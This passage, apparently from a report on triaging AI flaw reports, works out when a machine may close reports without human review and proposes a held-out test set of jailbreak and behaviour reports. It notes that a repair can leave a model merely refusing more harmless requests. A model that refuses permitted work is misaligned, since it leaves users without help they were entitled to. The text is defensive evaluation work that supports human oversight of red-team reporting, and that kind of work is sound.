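If a review takes one hour and missing a real flaw is as bad as losing 500 hours of work, rejecting a report without review makes sense only when the chance that it is valid is below 0.2%. By the estimate above, about 9% of the reports that Elastic's system rejected were valid (19 of 210), so Elastic is right to have a person make the final decision.

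A developer can find out whether a tool meets this standard by having people review reports that the tool wanted to close. If none of *n* such reports turns out to be real, the true share is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a failure that never reappears. The number of reviews needed is therefore

*n* = 3 × *L* ÷ *R*,

which is 1,500 in this example. That leads to a simple rule: a machine may close a report without a person only after people have checked that many of its rejections of similar reports and found no real flaw among them.

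The number of reviews the rule requires varies widely between reports. If a chatbot occasionally formats a table badly, losing a report about it might add 20 hours of work, so 60 clean reviews would be enough. For a report that a model helps people make biological weapons, *L* is so large that no realistic number of reviews would be enough, and a person should read every such report. Larger programmes can also collect the rejections they need sooner. Microsoft receives enough reports to collect 1,500 rejections in less than a month, while at the rate of Google's first year of AI reports, it would take more than ten years.

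A developer can reduce *L* by making mistakes easier to reverse. If half of the reporters whose valid reports are rejected appeal successfully, the expected loss and the number of reviews both roughly halve. The developer should also continue to have a person check a random sample of rejections, and restart the count after a major change to the tool or the model, since IssueTAG's results show how quickly old training data becomes unreliable.

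The rule assumes that the reviewer would recognise a real flaw. If reviewers catch only 80% of real flaws, each review is worth less, so the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. Tired or rushed reviewers would raise it further, but that is a better reason to give them fewer reports than to close more reports without review.

### A test set for AI flaw reports

The systems above mostly handle reports about ordinary software. For reports about a model's behaviour, the published figures tend to describe what triagers decided. Google changed a product after about one report in six, and the DEF CON panel sent most reports back at first. Neither figure measures how often the triagers were right. To measure that, someone would have to establish independently how each report should have been handled.

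A test set for this purpose could work as follows.

1. A developer collects every report it receives over a period, in order of arrival, including the ones it closed. Tools train on the older reports and are tested on the newer ones.
2. Two people label each test report independently for duplicates, severity and owner, without seeing any tool's suggestions or the original triager's decision. A third person settles disagreements, but the set keeps all the original labels.
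3. A program measures each prompt's reproduction rate on a saved copy of the model version that the reporter used. The set records the conditions, the outputs and the grader's error rates.
4. After each repair, the program reruns all the prompts, along with harmless requests that resemble them. The results show which reports stopped working together and whether the model had simply begun to refuse more.

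The two labels are needed because triage has no perfect answer key. Keeping both lets researchers compare a tool with each expert and score the cases where the experts agreed separately from those where they disagreed.

Finding the duplicates would be the hardest part. The labellers could check the top suggestions from several search tools, then search by hand for duplicates of a sample of reports to estimate how many all the tools missed.

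The later check against repairs would also test the human labels. If a repair for one jailbreak barely affected another, closing the second as a duplicate would have been a mistake, even if both labellers had linked the two. One repair could also fix the flaws in two reports that nobody had linked.

The test set would have to be fairly large. If 20% of reports are duplicates, 200 test reports contain 40, and a measured recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 test reports, the margin falls to 7 points. If two labellers each spent 45 minutes on every report, labelling 1,000 reports would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's time. Few developers are likely to receive enough jailbreak reports to do this alone, so several would probably have to pool theirs.

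Publishing the collected reports would release working jailbreaks, so an outside body could keep the newest reports private, run other people's tools on them and publish only the scores. This would also make it harder for developers to improve a tool by studying its mistakes on the test reports, as Elastic's engineers reasonably did with the reports they had. For each tool and type of flaw, the body would publish the share of real flaws wrongly closed, the share that reached the right team, and the hours of human work required. Separate figures would prevent good results on common jailbreaks from hiding failures on rare and dangerous ones.
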